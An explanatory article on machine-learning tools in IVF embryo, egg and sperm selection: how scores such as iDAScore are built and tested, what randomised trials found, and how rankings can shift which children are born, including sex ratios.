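# Safeguards for AI in embryo selection and other clinical decisions that affect heritable traits

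## How embryos are chosen in IVF and where machine learning enters

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a fertility treatment in which a laboratory combines eggs and sperm outside the body and a clinic transfers a resulting embryo to the womb. One round of treatment often produces several embryos, and embryologists, the laboratory scientists who tend them, have traditionally decided by eye which to transfer, freeze or discard. Some clinics now also use machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software derives its rules from past cases rather than from a programmer. Sibling embryos carry different genomes, so a tool that influences the choice among them also influences which genes pass to the next generation. Possible safeguards include explanations of a model's output, records of its use, audits, human review and the patient's informed consent.

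### One cycle of treatment

A cycle usually starts with hormone injections that make the ovaries ripen several eggs at once. The clinic follows progress with blood tests or ultrasound scans. A doctor then collects the eggs with a needle passed through the vagina under ultrasound guidance, according to *Information for the public* from NICE, which writes clinical guidance for the health service in England. The laboratory places the eggs in a dish with sperm from a partner or donor. If the sperm are few or swim poorly, an embryologist instead injects a single sperm into each egg, a method called intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI).

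Fertilisation takes about eighteen hours, according to *Outline of a typical IVF cycle* by the patient charity Fertility Network UK, and an embryo usually has four to eight cells two to three days after egg collection. By the fifth or sixth day it should have become a blastocyst, a hollow ball with a clump of cells inside. The clump, called the inner cell mass, gives rise to the fetus, and the outer layer, the trophectoderm, forms most of the placenta. Some incubators contain a camera that photographs the embryos at short intervals, and many embryo-scoring models use the resulting time-lapse video.

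The embryologist grades the blastocysts and, if the patient is having genetic tests, removes a few cells from those of good quality. At the British clinic HSFC, an embryologist and an AI model together assess which embryos are suitable for use. The clinic then freezes these embryos, and transfers a fresh one only in rare cases. Other clinics transfer one fresh embryo and freeze the rest. *In vitro fertilisation (IVF)*, a patient guide from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates British fertility clinics, explains that clinics hold embryos back because transferring two raises the chance of twins or triplets, with the health risks that those bring. The patient can use the frozen embryos if the first transfer fails or if they want another baby. The sibling embryos from one patient are called a cohort.

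### Grading by appearance

Morphological grading is an embryologist's visual rating of an embryo. Under the widely used Gardner system a blastocyst receives a grade such as 4AB. The trial report *Effect of progesterone timing on live birth rates in day-6 blastocyst frozen-thawed embryo transfer cycles* spells out the code:

- The number describes expansion. At 3 the fluid-filled cavity fills the embryo, at 4 the embryo has grown and thinned its shell, at 5 it is hatching, and at 6 it is fully out.
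- The first letter rates the inner cell mass, from A (many tightly packed cells) to C (very few).
- The second letter rates the outer layer, from A (many cells in a cohesive sheet) to C (very few large cells).

In that trial the clinic froze embryos graded 3BC or better, and counted 3BB or better as good quality.

*The Istanbul consensus update* (Coticchio, Ahlström et al., 2025), the international guidance on embryo assessment, distinguishes three steps that people often conflate. Grading gives each embryo a quality score. Ranking puts the usable embryos in order of preference for transfer. Selection combines the ranking with other factors to decide which embryo to transfer to the womb. Embryologists also decide which embryos are usable, and discarded embryos are not ranked.

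Embryo grading remains largely subjective. Dirican (2026), in *Automation in the IVF laboratory in 2026*, describes a study in which ten experienced embryologists each picked one day-5 embryo from each of 100 cases. All ten picked the same embryo in only half of the cases. In the other half, the embryo transferred first would have depended partly on which embryologist chose it. This inconsistency is a large part of the argument for automated scoring.

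### Genetic tests and what a biopsy can show

A grade describes how an embryo looks. Preimplantation genetic testing (PGT) examines its DNA, and a 2024 paper by HFEA staff for the authority's scientific committee describes four types:

- **PGT-M** looks for a single-gene disease that the parents know they could pass on.
- **PGT-SR** looks for missing, duplicated or inverted stretches of chromosome, usually because a parent carries a known rearrangement.
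- **PGT-A** counts chromosomes. An embryo with the normal number is euploid and one with an abnormal number is aneuploid, which can cause miscarriage or a failed cycle.
- **PGT-P** estimates the risk of conditions that many genes influence, such as heart disease or diabetes, by means of a polygenic score, a weighted sum of many common genetic variants.

British clinics offer the first three, but PGT-P does not meet the criteria in British law. The benefit of PGT-A is disputed. HFEA rates it red on whether it raises most patients' chance of having a baby, because the test often leaves fewer embryos to transfer. In Scientific American's *Can AI help improve the chances of a successful IVF pregnancy?*, the reproductive endocrinologist David Sable associates it with more live births. The two views may differ because one considers births per transfer and the other births per patient. The test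 removes embryos before transfer, so births per transfer can rise while births per patient stay flat.

The standard tests use DNA from a few cells of the embryo's outer layer. For an inherited variant, these cells are reasonable evidence about the whole embryo because every cell descends from the same fertilised egg, though the laboratory has to copy a tiny amount of DNA many times and copying can fail. Chromosome number is harder to judge from a few cells because errors can also arise as cells divide after fertilisation, which can produce a mosaic embryo with both normal and abnormal cells.

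Suppose 30% of an embryo's outer cells are aneuploid and the embryologist removes five at random. The chance that all five are normal, making the embryo look entirely euploid, is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. A sample can also overstate the share of abnormal cells. A 2024 study by Zou and colleagues, summarised by the HFEA, counted embryos with under 20% abnormal cells as euploid. If the true share is 10%, a five-cell sample has a 41% chance of including at least one abnormal cell, which would put the reading at 20% or more. Abnormal cells probably cluster in real embryos, which would make a small sample even less reliable.

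Direct comparisons between a biopsy and the rest of the embryo are few and small. HFEA describes one in which Shitara and colleagues thawed 20 blastocysts, grew them for up to ten more days and compared the chromosomes of the resulting cells with the earlier biopsy. The results agreed in 43.8% of cases. Extended growth in a dish may change which cells survive, so this figure is a poor guide to the error rate of ordinary clinical biopsies, but it is a reason not to assume that a biopsy represents the whole embryo. Even a perfect reading of the DNA would not settle whether the embryo will implant or how the child will develop.

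### Selection and editing

A clinical decision affects heritable traits if it changes which genome goes into a pregnancy or changes the genome itself, even if nobody intends this. For example, an embryologist makes such a decision when choosing the best-looking blastocyst to transfer.

For example, a couple might have five embryos, A to E. One parent carries a variant that causes a serious disease in anyone who inherits a single copy, and embryos A, C and D have inherited it. A has the best grade, followed by C, B, D and E. If the clinic chooses by appearance alone, it transfers A. If it also uses PGT-M, it rules out the three embryos with the variant and transfers B. Both choices are *selection*, because the clinic decides which of five possible people gets a chance to be born without changing any of the genomes.

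*Editing* would mean keeping A and altering the variant inside it. The child would then have A's genome except at the edited site, plus any accidental changes from the procedure. If all five embryos carry the variant, selection cannot avoid it, but editing in principle could. Selection is also much less precise. When the clinic chooses B over A to avoid one variant, the child gets B's whole genome instead of A's, and siblings differ at a very large number of other places that no test examined.

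For now, machine learning affects heritable traits through selection rather than editing. A table in the papers for the HFEA's *Scientific and Clinical Advances Advisory Committee (SCAAC)* (2026) classes heritable editing as technically feasible but unlikely to enter clinical use within three years, and lists AI in fertility treatment among the techniques that are already in use or likely to be within that time.

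### Training data, labels, AUC and black boxes

Developers train a model to judge embryos using training data, a large collection of past embryo images or videos. Each has a training label, the answer the model should learn to predict, such as an embryologist's grade, a euploid test result, a fetal heartbeat or a live birth. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring its predictions as close as possible to the labels. *Artificial intelligence in the in vitro fertilization laboratory* (2026), a committee opinion from the American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), calls for testing the trained model on new data, then in a trial under real clinical conditions, preferably a randomised one.

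What a model learns depends heavily on the label it is trained to predict. A model trained on embryo grades will imitate the graders, including their inconsistencies. Pregnancy is closer to what patients want, but it can only be observed for embryos that were transferred. ASRM reports that one commercial model's dataset held 115,832 embryos, of which 14,644, or about one in eight, had been transferred with a known outcome. Clinics had already picked those embryos because they looked promising, and nobody knows how the rest would have fared.

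Developers often report performance as an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two embryos that led to pregnancy scored 8 and 5, and three that did not scored 6, 4 and 3. If each successful embryo is paired with each unsuccessful one, the successful embryo has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

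An AUC means little unless the reader knows what the model was predicting. In Dirican's review, one model had an AUC above 0.98 for sorting blastocysts by visual quality, and another had an AUC of 0.62 to 0.71 for predicting what happened after transfer. A high AUC also does not guarantee a good choice among sibling embryos, because many of the pairs used to calculate it may compare a younger patient's embryo with an older patient's, and clinics never have to choose between those.

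Most image models are also black boxes, which *Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* describes as systems whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose intermediate steps they cannot readily follow. This can be because the model is complex or because a company keeps its workings secret. In an interpretable model, a person can follow the actual steps. *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection* gives decision trees and linear models as examples and contrasts them with deep learning, in which a network of many layers learns its own patterns from the raw image.

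### Where the models enter

Machine learning can influence the outcome at five points, and different people act on the output at each.

| Point of entry | Input | Output | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of egg or sperm | Egg images; video of moving sperm | A score, or measurements of each sperm | Embryologist; for donor eggs, also the staff who allocate them |
| Embryo ranking | Still images or time-lapse video | An embryo score | Embryologist, then doctor and patient |
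| Prediction of chromosome number | Embryo images, sometimes with patient data | Probability that the embryo is euploid | Embryologist; doctor and patient if they are weighing a biopsy |
| Polygenic scoring | Embryo DNA | Estimated risk of a disease, or a predicted trait | Prospective parents, ideally with a genetic counsellor |
| Variant interpretation | A rare variant in a parent or embryo | Estimate of whether it is harmful | Laboratory geneticist, then doctor and couple |

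Choosing eggs and sperm narrows the range of genomes before any embryo exists. Gardner, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) note in *Oocyte quality in the era of AI* that appearance is still the standard measure of an egg's quality. The HFEA reports, however, that some clinics have used a model's egg scores to help allocate donor eggs. In those clinics, the scores can also affect which recipient gets which donor's eggs.

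At the ranking stage, Dirican expects embryologists to check the software's grades and settle borderline cases instead of grading embryos themselves. The patient may hear only the final recommendation. Predicting chromosome number from images needs no biopsy, but the fully automated models that ASRM cites reach an AUC of 0.76. Given one aneuploid and one euploid embryo, such a model would rank the aneuploid one higher about a quarter of the time.

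Polygenic scores go to the parents, who may have no training in reading them. Variant interpretation can come earlier than everything else in the table. If a laboratory classifies a parent's variant as harmful, the couple may seek PGT-M, and every embryo that carries the variant is then excluded. If the laboratory classifies it as harmless, they may never have their embryos tested. General-purpose chatbots can also influence these decisions, and they are less controlled. HFEA staff warn that generative AI can misreport how recessive conditions pass from parent to child.

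### When the order of transfer matters

A ranking determines which embryo is transferred first, but it affects a patient's overall chance of having a baby less than one might expect. Dirican points out that when a patient transfers frozen embryos one at a time, ranking changes only their order, so it cannot change the total chance of a live birth if the patient eventually uses them all.

Suppose embryos A to E have chances of 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of producing a baby, and each transfer is independent of the others. The chance that all five fail is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 15%, whatever the order. A patient who keeps going until she succeeds or runs out therefore has about an 85% chance of a baby however the embryos are ranked. A good ranking saves her time and failed transfers. She can expect about 2.2 transfers if the embryos are used from best to worst, and about 3.4 from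 worst to best.

The order in which embryos are transferred does affect which baby the patient has. If she stops after one birth, embryo A has a 50% chance of becoming her child when it is transferred first, but only a 15% chance when it is transferred last. Two rankings with identical success rates can therefore produce different children, and a study that counts only births would miss the difference. The order has no effect on who is born only if the patient has every embryo transferred, regardless of earlier successes.

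Many patients stop sooner. In the largest randomised trial of AI selection, just under half of the patients became pregnant after selection, whichever method was used. A patient who wants one child and succeeds on the first transfer does not need the remaining embryos. Others stop because of the cost or emotional strain, or because they separate or fall ill. Some embryos do not survive thawing.

Dirican's argument holds for a score that only ranks embryos. If the clinic also discards embryos that score below a cut-off, the patient can never use them, so a wrong score can prevent a birth as well as change which child she has.

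## Models that score eggs, sperm and embryos from images

The largest randomised trial of AI selection tested iDAScore, a deep-learning model from Vitrolife, which also makes the incubators it runs in. iDAScore gives each embryo in a cohort a score from 1.0 to 9.9, and the clinic can transfer the embryos in order of score. Both its developers and outside groups have published on it, so readers can trace how it turns raw video into a score.

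### How iDAScore turns a video into a number

The incubator photographs each embryo every ten minutes. In *Predictive Ability of an Objective and Time-Saving Blastocyst Scoring Model*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied iDAScore to 6,291 past transfers at a hospital in Wuhan. They report that the model takes 128 frames, one per hour, from 12 hours after insemination to 140 hours (day 6). Each frame is 256 by 256 pixels, so the model receives about 8.4 million pixels per embryo. It receives no other information, not even the patient's age, and embryologists don't have to mark when the cells divided.

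*Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with two stages. The first, a three-dimensional convolutional network, slides small pattern detectors across the width and height of the picture and through time, so a detector can respond to a change, such as a cell dividing, as well as to a shape. The second, a bidirectional long short-term memory network, processes the resulting sequence forwards and backwards and condenses it into a prediction.

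iDAScore is the commercial model, mentioned earlier, whose dataset held 115,832 embryos. They came from 18 clinics. According to Cimadomo, Chiappetta and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automation in IVF*, 4,337 of the 14,644 transferred embryos produced a fetal heartbeat and 10,307 did not. The developers presumed that the other 101,188, which clinics had discarded, would have failed, so about seven in eight of the labels are presumptions. Most are probably right, since clinics discard embryos that have stopped growing or look very poor. Where a presumption is wrong, the model learns to repeat an embryologist's mistake.

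The clinics also chose embryos in different ways. *Robust and generalizable embryo selection based on artificial intelligence* (Berntsen, Rimestad and colleagues, 2022), the developers' own paper, lists Gardner grades, KIDScore (an older scoring system), clinics' own models and genetic tests. The data do not record which method led to which transfer, so the developers could not correct for the differences.

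During training, the software randomly cut patches out of the videos, shifted and flipped the picture, and changed its size and brightness, which makes a network less likely to rely on accidental details. It then penalised wrong predictions using a formula called focal loss. If *p* is the probability the model gave the correct answer, the penalty is proportional to (1 − *p*)² × (−log *p*). The penalty is about 0.001 when *p* is 90% and about 0.17 when *p* is 50%, roughly 160 times as much. Under the ordinary logarithmic penalty, the ratio would be less than seven. Focal loss concentrates training on the difficult cases, which matters when most of the examples are obviously poor embryos.

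The software rescales the network's output, which lies between 0 and 1, to a score from 1.0 to 9.9. The score looks like a mark out of ten and is not a probability. In the Wuhan data, 70.4% of transfers led to pregnancy when the embryo scored 9.4 to 9.9, compared with 44.0% when it scored 8.0 or less. About half of the transferred embryos scored 9.0 or more, so for a patient with several good embryos, most of the choices that matter are between scores in the top tenth of the scale.

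### What a fetal heartbeat leaves out

A heartbeat on an early ultrasound scan is an intermediate result. Of the 3,707 pregnancies in the Wuhan study, 17.4% ended in miscarriage. The model was trained only to predict a heartbeat, but its score also gave some information about later outcomes. From the lowest score group to the highest, the miscarriage rate fell from 23.1% to 13.7% and the live birth rate rose from 33.2% to 59.8%.

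The label contains nothing about the child's health. An embryo with a variant that causes Huntington's disease in middle age gets the same label as a healthy sibling if both produce a heartbeat, so training does not teach the model to rank one above the other. Ma and colleagues found no significant difference between score groups in birth weight, length of pregnancy or birth defects, which is mildly reassuring, although the sex ratio did differ (see the next section). But each group contained only hundreds of births, too few to detect a modest change in the rate of a rare defect, and the researchers did not follow the children past the newborn period.

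The training data also label a healthy embryo as a negative example when it fails because of the lining of the womb or a difficult transfer. No model can predict such failures from a video of the embryo, so they limit how accurate a model can be.

### The Illingworth trial

Illingworth and colleagues enrolled 1,066 women under 42 at 14 clinics in Australia and Europe between 2020 and 2022. Each had at least two early blastocysts on day 5, and none was using donor eggs or planning a genetic test. An embryologist first chose the best blastocyst by a fixed grading scheme and recorded the choice. A computer then randomly assigned the patient to one of two groups. In the control group, the clinic transferred the embryologist's choice. In the AI group, the clinic ran iDAScore and transferred the embryo with the highest score. The patient and her doctor did not learn which group she was in until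 after the transfer.

In the AI group, 248 of 533 patients (46.5%) had a pregnancy with a fetal heartbeat, compared with 257 of 533 (48.2%) in the control group, a difference of −1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −7.7 to +4.3). The investigators, writing in Medical Xpress (2024), called this "virtually no difference". The two rates are close, but the interval is also compatible with a real difference in either direction. Live birth rates were 39.8% in the AI group and 43.5% in the control group.

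The trial tested whether AI selection is *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, here five percentage points. Showing this required the whole confidence interval to lie above −5. The interval extended below −5, so the trial could not rule out a loss of more than five pregnancies per hundred patients. The trial did not show harm either, which would have required the whole interval to lie below zero.

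Illingworth and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that AI selection would raise the pregnancy rate by at least five points, which would have put the true difference ten points above the margin. Without that benefit, the trial was too small. It had 533 patients per group, but the standard formula requires about 1,900 if the two methods are assumed to be equally good. Illingworth and colleagues partly attribute the result to the pregnancy rate in the control group, which they had expected to be 35.4%, but this explains little. With the assumed benefit, the formula requires 494 patients per group at the expected rate and about 525 at the actual one, both fewer than the trial had. The researchers estimate that a new trial would need about 7,800 participants if the true difference is −1.7 points.

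The trial was also less sensitive than its size suggests because the two methods usually agreed. In the AI group, iDAScore and the embryologist chose the same embryo for 65.8% of patients, who would have had the same transfer in either group. If the whole difference arose among the other third, the overall difference of −1.7 points would be about −5 points for them, with an interval from more than 20 points worse to more than 10 points better. A trial that randomised only patients for whom the methods disagree could compare them with far fewer people.

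One subgroup did worse with AI. Among patients whose clinic froze all their embryos before the first transfer, the pregnancy rate was 49.5% with iDAScore and 61.3% with grading. Among those who had a fresh transfer, it was 48.1% with iDAScore and 44.5% with grading. The investigators suggest that iDAScore may favour embryos that tolerate freezing poorly, but they say chance could also explain the result. Chance is a serious possibility, because they examined several subgroups and the pregnancy rate for frozen transfers in the control group was unusually high.

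The clear gain was speed. In a smaller study with 38 patients, staff took an average of 21 seconds to open a patient's file and choose an embryo with iDAScore, compared with 208 seconds by eye. These times cover the whole choice for one patient, although Dirican's review gives them as times per embryo. A laboratory that treats 1,000 patients a year would save about 52 hours. Vitrolife funded the trial and its employees helped to design it and write it up, while independent organisations collected and analysed the data.

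### A second trial with a wider margin

In May 2026, the FDA (2026), the US regulator of medical devices, published results from a second randomised trial, LOTUS. It tested Embryo Predict, Alife Health's model that scores a still image from an ordinary microscope. Embryologists at seven US clinics used the score alongside their own grades and could overrule it, which they did for 25 of 133 patients. The trial enrolled 444 people, and the main analysis covered the 283 who had a transfer and at least two suitable embryos.

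| | Illingworth and colleagues | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in main analysis | 1,066 | 283 |
| Pregnancy rate with AI | 46.5% | 72.9% |
| Pregnancy rate with grading alone | 48.2% | 68.0% |
| Difference, in points | −1.7 | +4.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | −7.7 to +4.3 | −5.7 to +15.6 |
| Margin the investigators chose | 5 points | 10 points |
| Non-inferior with a 5-point margin? | No | No |
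| Non-inferior with a 10-point margin? | Yes | Yes |

An appraisal of the field, *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization*, calls the two results divergent and attributes this to differences in the software, control groups and patients. The different margins are a simpler explanation, because with the same margin both trials would have passed or both would have failed. A ten-point margin is also generous, since it would let a clinic call a method non-inferior even if it might result in nearly one fewer pregnancy for every ten patients. Alife Health acknowledges in the summary it submitted to the FDA that the data do not support a claim of better pregnancy outcomes than standard care.

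LOTUS may be the small 2025 trial that Scientific American cites, without naming it, as evidence that AI is at least as good as traditional selection. A larger trial is under way in Brussels. According to the registry entry reproduced in DecenTrialz's *Evaluation of a Fully Automated AI Tool for Embryo Ranking*, the university hospital there is recruiting 1,325 patients who will have all their embryos frozen. Either iDAScore or an embryologist will rank the embryos, and the investigators will compare how many transfers each group needs to achieve a pregnancy. That number is a better test of a ranking than the outcome of the first transfer, and the trial covers the group in which iDAScore did worst.

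### Trials of time-lapse imaging

Many embryo-scoring models depend on time-lapse incubators, and trials of the incubators have been disappointing too. Dirican cites a systematic review by Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. The review pooled nine trials with 2,955 participants and found no evidence that time-lapse imaging changed live birth or pregnancy rates, though the quality of the evidence was low or very low. In a later trial of nearly 1,600 participants in Britain and Hong Kong, live birth rates were 33.7% with time-lapse imaging and 33% without, according to Scientific American. Queen Mary University of London's *Largest international trial of time lapse imaging systems* concludes that the technique does not improve treatment outcomes.

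A patient in such a trial may benefit from the undisturbed incubator, from the extra information in the video or from neither. The Dutch SelecTIMO trial separated these effects by comparing three groups: time-lapse incubation with a machine-learning algorithm to help select embryos, time-lapse incubation without the algorithm, and ordinary culture and grading. The algorithm predicted on day 3 which embryos would become blastocysts. Illingworth and colleagues report that the algorithm made no difference to ongoing pregnancies. A follow-up, *Obstetric and perinatal outcomes* (2026), found comparable results for mothers and newborns in all three groups.

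A trial of KIDScore also found no difference in ongoing pregnancies. KIDScore did not save much time either, because embryologists had to enter measurements by hand. iDAScore removes that work, so it can save time even without increasing pregnancies.

### Why models look better on past data

Studies of past treatments are much more favourable to AI. Salih and colleagues (2023), in *Embryo selection through artificial intelligence versus embryologists*, reviewed the comparisons and found that models were generally more accurate, though they varied widely. Scientific American quotes accuracies of 81.5% for AI and 51% for embryologists from a 2023 review. The embryologists' figure is close to chance, which suggests that the test was not much like their job. They normally choose the best embryo from a cohort rather than forecast whether a single embryo will succeed.

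*Embryo selection with artificial intelligence* (Kragh and Karstoft, 2021) asks whether researchers should judge models by how well they rank embryos. An AUC that mixes younger and older patients can be a very poor guide to how well a model ranks siblings. Suppose a clinic transfers 100 embryos from younger patients, of which 60 succeed, and 100 from older patients, of which 10 succeed. A model scores every embryo from a younger patient high and every embryo from an older patient low. Pairing each of the 70 successes with each of the 130 failures gives 9,100 pairs. The model ranks 5,400 of them correctly and 400 wrongly. The other 3,300 are ties, which count as half. The model's AUC is therefore 0.77, even though it gives all the embryos in a patient's cohort the same score.

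This effect may explain part of the performance of real models. Embryo Predict's final step combines the image score with the patient's age, whether the egg came from a donor, and the day of culture. Embryos from the same cycle share the first two, so these factors do little to help a patient choose among them, but they can raise an AUC calculated across patients. iDAScore does not use age directly, but Cimadomo and colleagues found that its scores fall slightly as maternal age rises, so it gets some information about age from the images.

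This advantage was much smaller in the company's other study of Embryo Predict. The investigators built 1,257 imaginary cohorts from 438 embryos with known outcomes, matching the embryos by age group, race and genetic test status. The model's choices had a pregnancy rate of 62.3%, those of five embryologists averaged 61.0%, and the rate among all 438 embryos was 62.6%. Neither the model nor the embryologists clearly did better than picking at random, though the comparison is rough because some embryos may have appeared in more cohorts than others. When all five embryologists agreed and the model disagreed, the pregnancy rate was 63.1% for the model's choices and 54.5% for theirs, but Alife Health acknowledges in its summary that the investigators did not correct for the number of comparisons they made.

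Real sibling embryos are even harder to rank because they have the same parents and grew in the same laboratory, and the embryologist has usually removed the obviously poor ones first. The remaining differences are small, and much of what determines success is not visible in the image or happens after the transfer.

Past data also rarely show what would have happened if the clinic had chosen differently. Cimadomo and colleagues studied 202 treatment cycles in Rome in which the patient had at least two euploid blastocysts and had already had a baby. iDAScore and the embryologists would have done equally well in 52% of the cycles. Following iDAScore would have led to a birth sooner in 15% and later in 3%, but these figures overstate the software's advantage. In another 29%, the embryologists' choice had produced a baby and the embryo iDAScore ranked highest was still frozen, so iDAScore could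 at best have matched the embryologists.

A low AI score is a poor reason to discard an embryo. EMJ's *AI in Embryology Expanding Beyond Embryo Selection* (2026), a report from the congress of the European fertility society ESHRE, describes a study of more than 10,500 blastocysts. Those with a good grade but a low AI score led to pregnancy 42.8% of the time, close to the clinic's overall rate of 46%, so discarding them would have lost many potential births.

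### Predicting chromosome number from images

Some developers hope to tell euploid from aneuploid embryos by appearance, which would avoid the cost and risk of a biopsy. Appearance carries some information about ploidy, but not much. Cimadomo and colleagues note that in a population of mostly older patients, about half of the best-looking blastocysts are aneuploid and about a quarter of the poor-looking ones are euploid.

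In one study, iDAScore was run on 3,604 blastocysts that had also had a chromosome test. Euploid embryos scored 7.0 on average, those with one abnormal chromosome 6.5, and those with several 5.8. The standard deviation within each group was about 2, so the groups overlapped heavily. The AUC for euploidy was 0.60, compared with 0.66 for the embryologists' assessment. *Deep Learning Models* (Selntigia, Maresca and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six studies of iDAScore and found AUCs for euploidy between 0.60 and 0.68. iDAScore was not trained on chromosome results, and some models designed to predict euploidy do better, but none of these figures would justify replacing a biopsy.

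iDAScore looked better than the embryologists on a different measure, almost entirely because it seldom produces ties. It ranked a euploid embryo first in 63% of the 587 cohorts that had both euploid and aneuploid embryos. The embryologists ranked a euploid embryo first in 47% and an aneuploid one first in 24%, and had a tie between the two kinds in 29%. Breaking those ties at random would have raised the embryologists' figure to about 61 or 62%.

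ERICA predicts an embryo's chromosome status from a single image. Dirican reports that 79% of the embryos it called euploid were euploid. That figure depends on how many embryos were euploid to begin with. It is a modest improvement on random choice if 70% of the embryos are euploid, as they might be for a young patient, but a large one if only 30% are. Palmer, Chavez-Badiola and colleagues found that ERICA picked euploid embryos better than embryologists did, and that both did better than chance. Chavez-Badiola also led the study that introduced ERICA, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

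There is some evidence that iDAScore predicts pregnancy partly by detecting signs of abnormal chromosomes. Selntigia and colleagues describe a test of its second version at several clinics, including one that transferred only euploid embryos, where its AUC for implantation fell to 0.516, barely above chance. They conclude that the score has little value once a chromosome test has removed the aneuploid embryos. However, in a study by Cimadomo and colleagues that also included only euploid transfers, the first version reached an AUC of 0.66 for live birth. Their patients, in Rome, were older and the clinic transferred embryos of widely varying quality, which may have given the model more visible differences to detect. The value of an embryo score after a chromosome test probably varies between clinics.

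### Retraining a model or moving it to another clinic

A finished model gives the same video the same score every time, which is an advantage over embryologists, who often disagree with one another. But training the same design twice on the same videos produces two different models, which may score the same video differently. This happens because training starts from random numbers inside the network and usually presents the examples in a random order.

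Two such models can have the same AUC and disagree about which embryo is best, so the AUC alone does not show how often they agree. Suppose each ranks 65% of pairs correctly. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every pair. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.65² + 0.35², or about 55%. If they never misrank the same pair, they agree on only 30%.

To test directly for this instability, researchers can retrain a model many times from different random starts and count how many patients would get a different first embryo. Illingworth, Cimadomo, Ma and their colleagues each tested a single finished version of iDAScore, so they did not measure it. One remedy is to average several networks, as Embryo Predict does with six, to cancel out some of the random variation.

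Small gaps between scores make the problem worse. A difference of 0.1 is enough for iDAScore to rank one embryo above another. In the Wuhan study, a large group of embryos scored between 9.0 and 9.3, so a slight shift in scores could change the rankings within many cohorts. This could change which child a patient has even if the clinic's pregnancy rate stays the same.

Moving a model to another clinic adds sources of error, because clinics differ in their microscopes, cameras, patients and methods of culturing embryos. The evidence on overall accuracy is fairly encouraging. In LOTUS, Embryo Predict had an AUC of 0.72 at the two clinics that had supplied training data and 0.73 at the others. *Application of a methodological framework for the development and multicenter validation* describes another model, tested at ten clinics in nine countries. Higher scores were associated with better outcomes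 even at clinics that had supplied no training data.

Neither result shows that the first-ranked embryo would stay the same if the equipment changed. Samples from individual clinics or types of equipment can also be small. Embryo Predict's AUC was 0.81 with one type of time-lapse incubator, but only 23 patients had embryos photographed in it. In the Illingworth trial, the ratio of the pregnancy rate with AI to the rate without it ranged from 0.23 to 2.08 across the 14 clinics, and every clinic's result was compatible with no difference. A clinic cannot tell from such figures how well a model will work there.

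New versions raise the same difficulty. The Illingworth trial used the first version of iDAScore throughout. By the time the results came out, Vitrolife had developed a second version, trained on 181,428 embryos from 22 clinics. The trial did not test this second version, which may well be better.

### Scoring eggs and choosing sperm

An egg-scoring model usually works from a photograph taken before fertilisation, and a typical training label is whether the egg later became a blastocyst. Blastocyst formation also depends on the sperm and the laboratory, so this label is even noisier than fetal heartbeat. The score often makes little difference for a patient using her own eggs, because the clinic normally tries to fertilise every mature egg.

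Donor eggs are different because someone has to decide who gets which ones. Suppose a donor provides twelve eggs for two recipients. If the egg scores are accurate, the clinic can use them to give both recipients a similar chance of a baby, or to give one a better chance. Dividing the eggs by score also affects who is born, even if the scores are worthless, because each egg carries a different half of the donor's genome.

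Sperm selection involves far more candidates. In ordinary IVF an embryologist adds thousands of sperm to the dish, 10,000 per egg in the Wuhan clinic, and one of them fertilises the egg without anyone choosing it. In ICSI the embryologist must pick one. Staining shows defects in a sperm's shape more clearly but makes the sperm unusable, so selection software has to work from video of live, unstained sperm. The software tracks how each sperm swims and measures its shape, and the embryologist or the machine then picks from the best candidates.

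Every sperm carries a different genome. A man has 23 pairs of chromosomes and each sperm gets one from each pair, which allows 2²³ combinations, or about 8.4 million. The chromosomes in each pair also exchange segments, which makes the real number far larger. One of the 23 is an X or a Y, which normally determines the child's sex. Replacing one healthy-looking sperm with another may have no measurable effect on the chance of pregnancy, but it changes half the genome of any resulting child. The embryologist Mina Alikani told Scientific American that AI for selecting eggs, sperm and embryos shows promise but that nobody has consistently shown that it improves outcomes.

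Robots can also carry out the injection. Dirican traces the first robotic ICSI to 2011, when a team built a workstation that tracked a sperm, immobilised it, drew it into a needle and injected it into a hamster egg. Automated and remotely operated systems have since produced healthy babies, though only in small, early studies. In 2026 Chavez-Badiola and colleagues published the first clinical results from a system that automates the laboratory process from end to end. The company behind the system ran the study, which compared automated and manual treatment of eggs from the same eleven selected patients. The manually treated eggs did somewhat better, but with so few patients the difference could easily be due to chance. Nobody has yet published a randomised comparison.

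## How a score can favour traits that nobody chose

Developers train iDAScore and similar models to predict pregnancy, not to select for traits such as sex or height, but ranking embryos by score can still make a trait more common among the children born. When nobody chose this shift, it is called *unintended selection*. It happens when embryos with the trait tend to score higher than their siblings without it, and the score determines which embryo the patient uses. A correlation between trait and score across patients is not enough, because the ranking only compares embryos from the same patient. The score has no effect if the patient has only one embryo.

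A score based on embryo images can shift the sex ratio even if nobody in the clinic knows the sex of any embryo. In deliberate selection, someone knows which embryos have a trait and uses that knowledge to choose. For example, a chromosome test reveals an embryo's sex. *Embryo Sex Identification Through Non-Invasive Artificial Intelligence (AI) Algorithm* (VerMilyea, 2023) cites a 2008 survey in which 42% of American clinics that ran such tests used them for non-medical sex selection. ASRM's *Use of reproductive technology for sex selection for nonmedical reasons* (2022) leaves practitioners free to provide or refuse this, and encourages clinics to adopt a policy on whether to consider sex when choosing embryos.

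Unintended selection is also different from prediction error. A model that misjudges embryos at random changes which children are born but doesn't make any trait more common. If male embryos implanted more often than female ones, a perfectly accurate model would rank male embryos higher on average, and more boys would be born. A model's accuracy therefore doesn't show whether it causes unintended selection.

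### Sex and iDAScore

Sex is the easiest trait to study because every birth record includes it. In the Wuhan study of 6,291 transfers, Ma and colleagues found that boys made up 48.2% of single births in the lowest score group and 61.2% in the highest, a difference of 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 7 to 19). Science News' *Egg-meet-sperm moments are equal opportunities for girls and boys* gives the usual ratio at birth as 105 boys to 100 girls, or 51.2% boys, and the ratio at conception as roughly equal.

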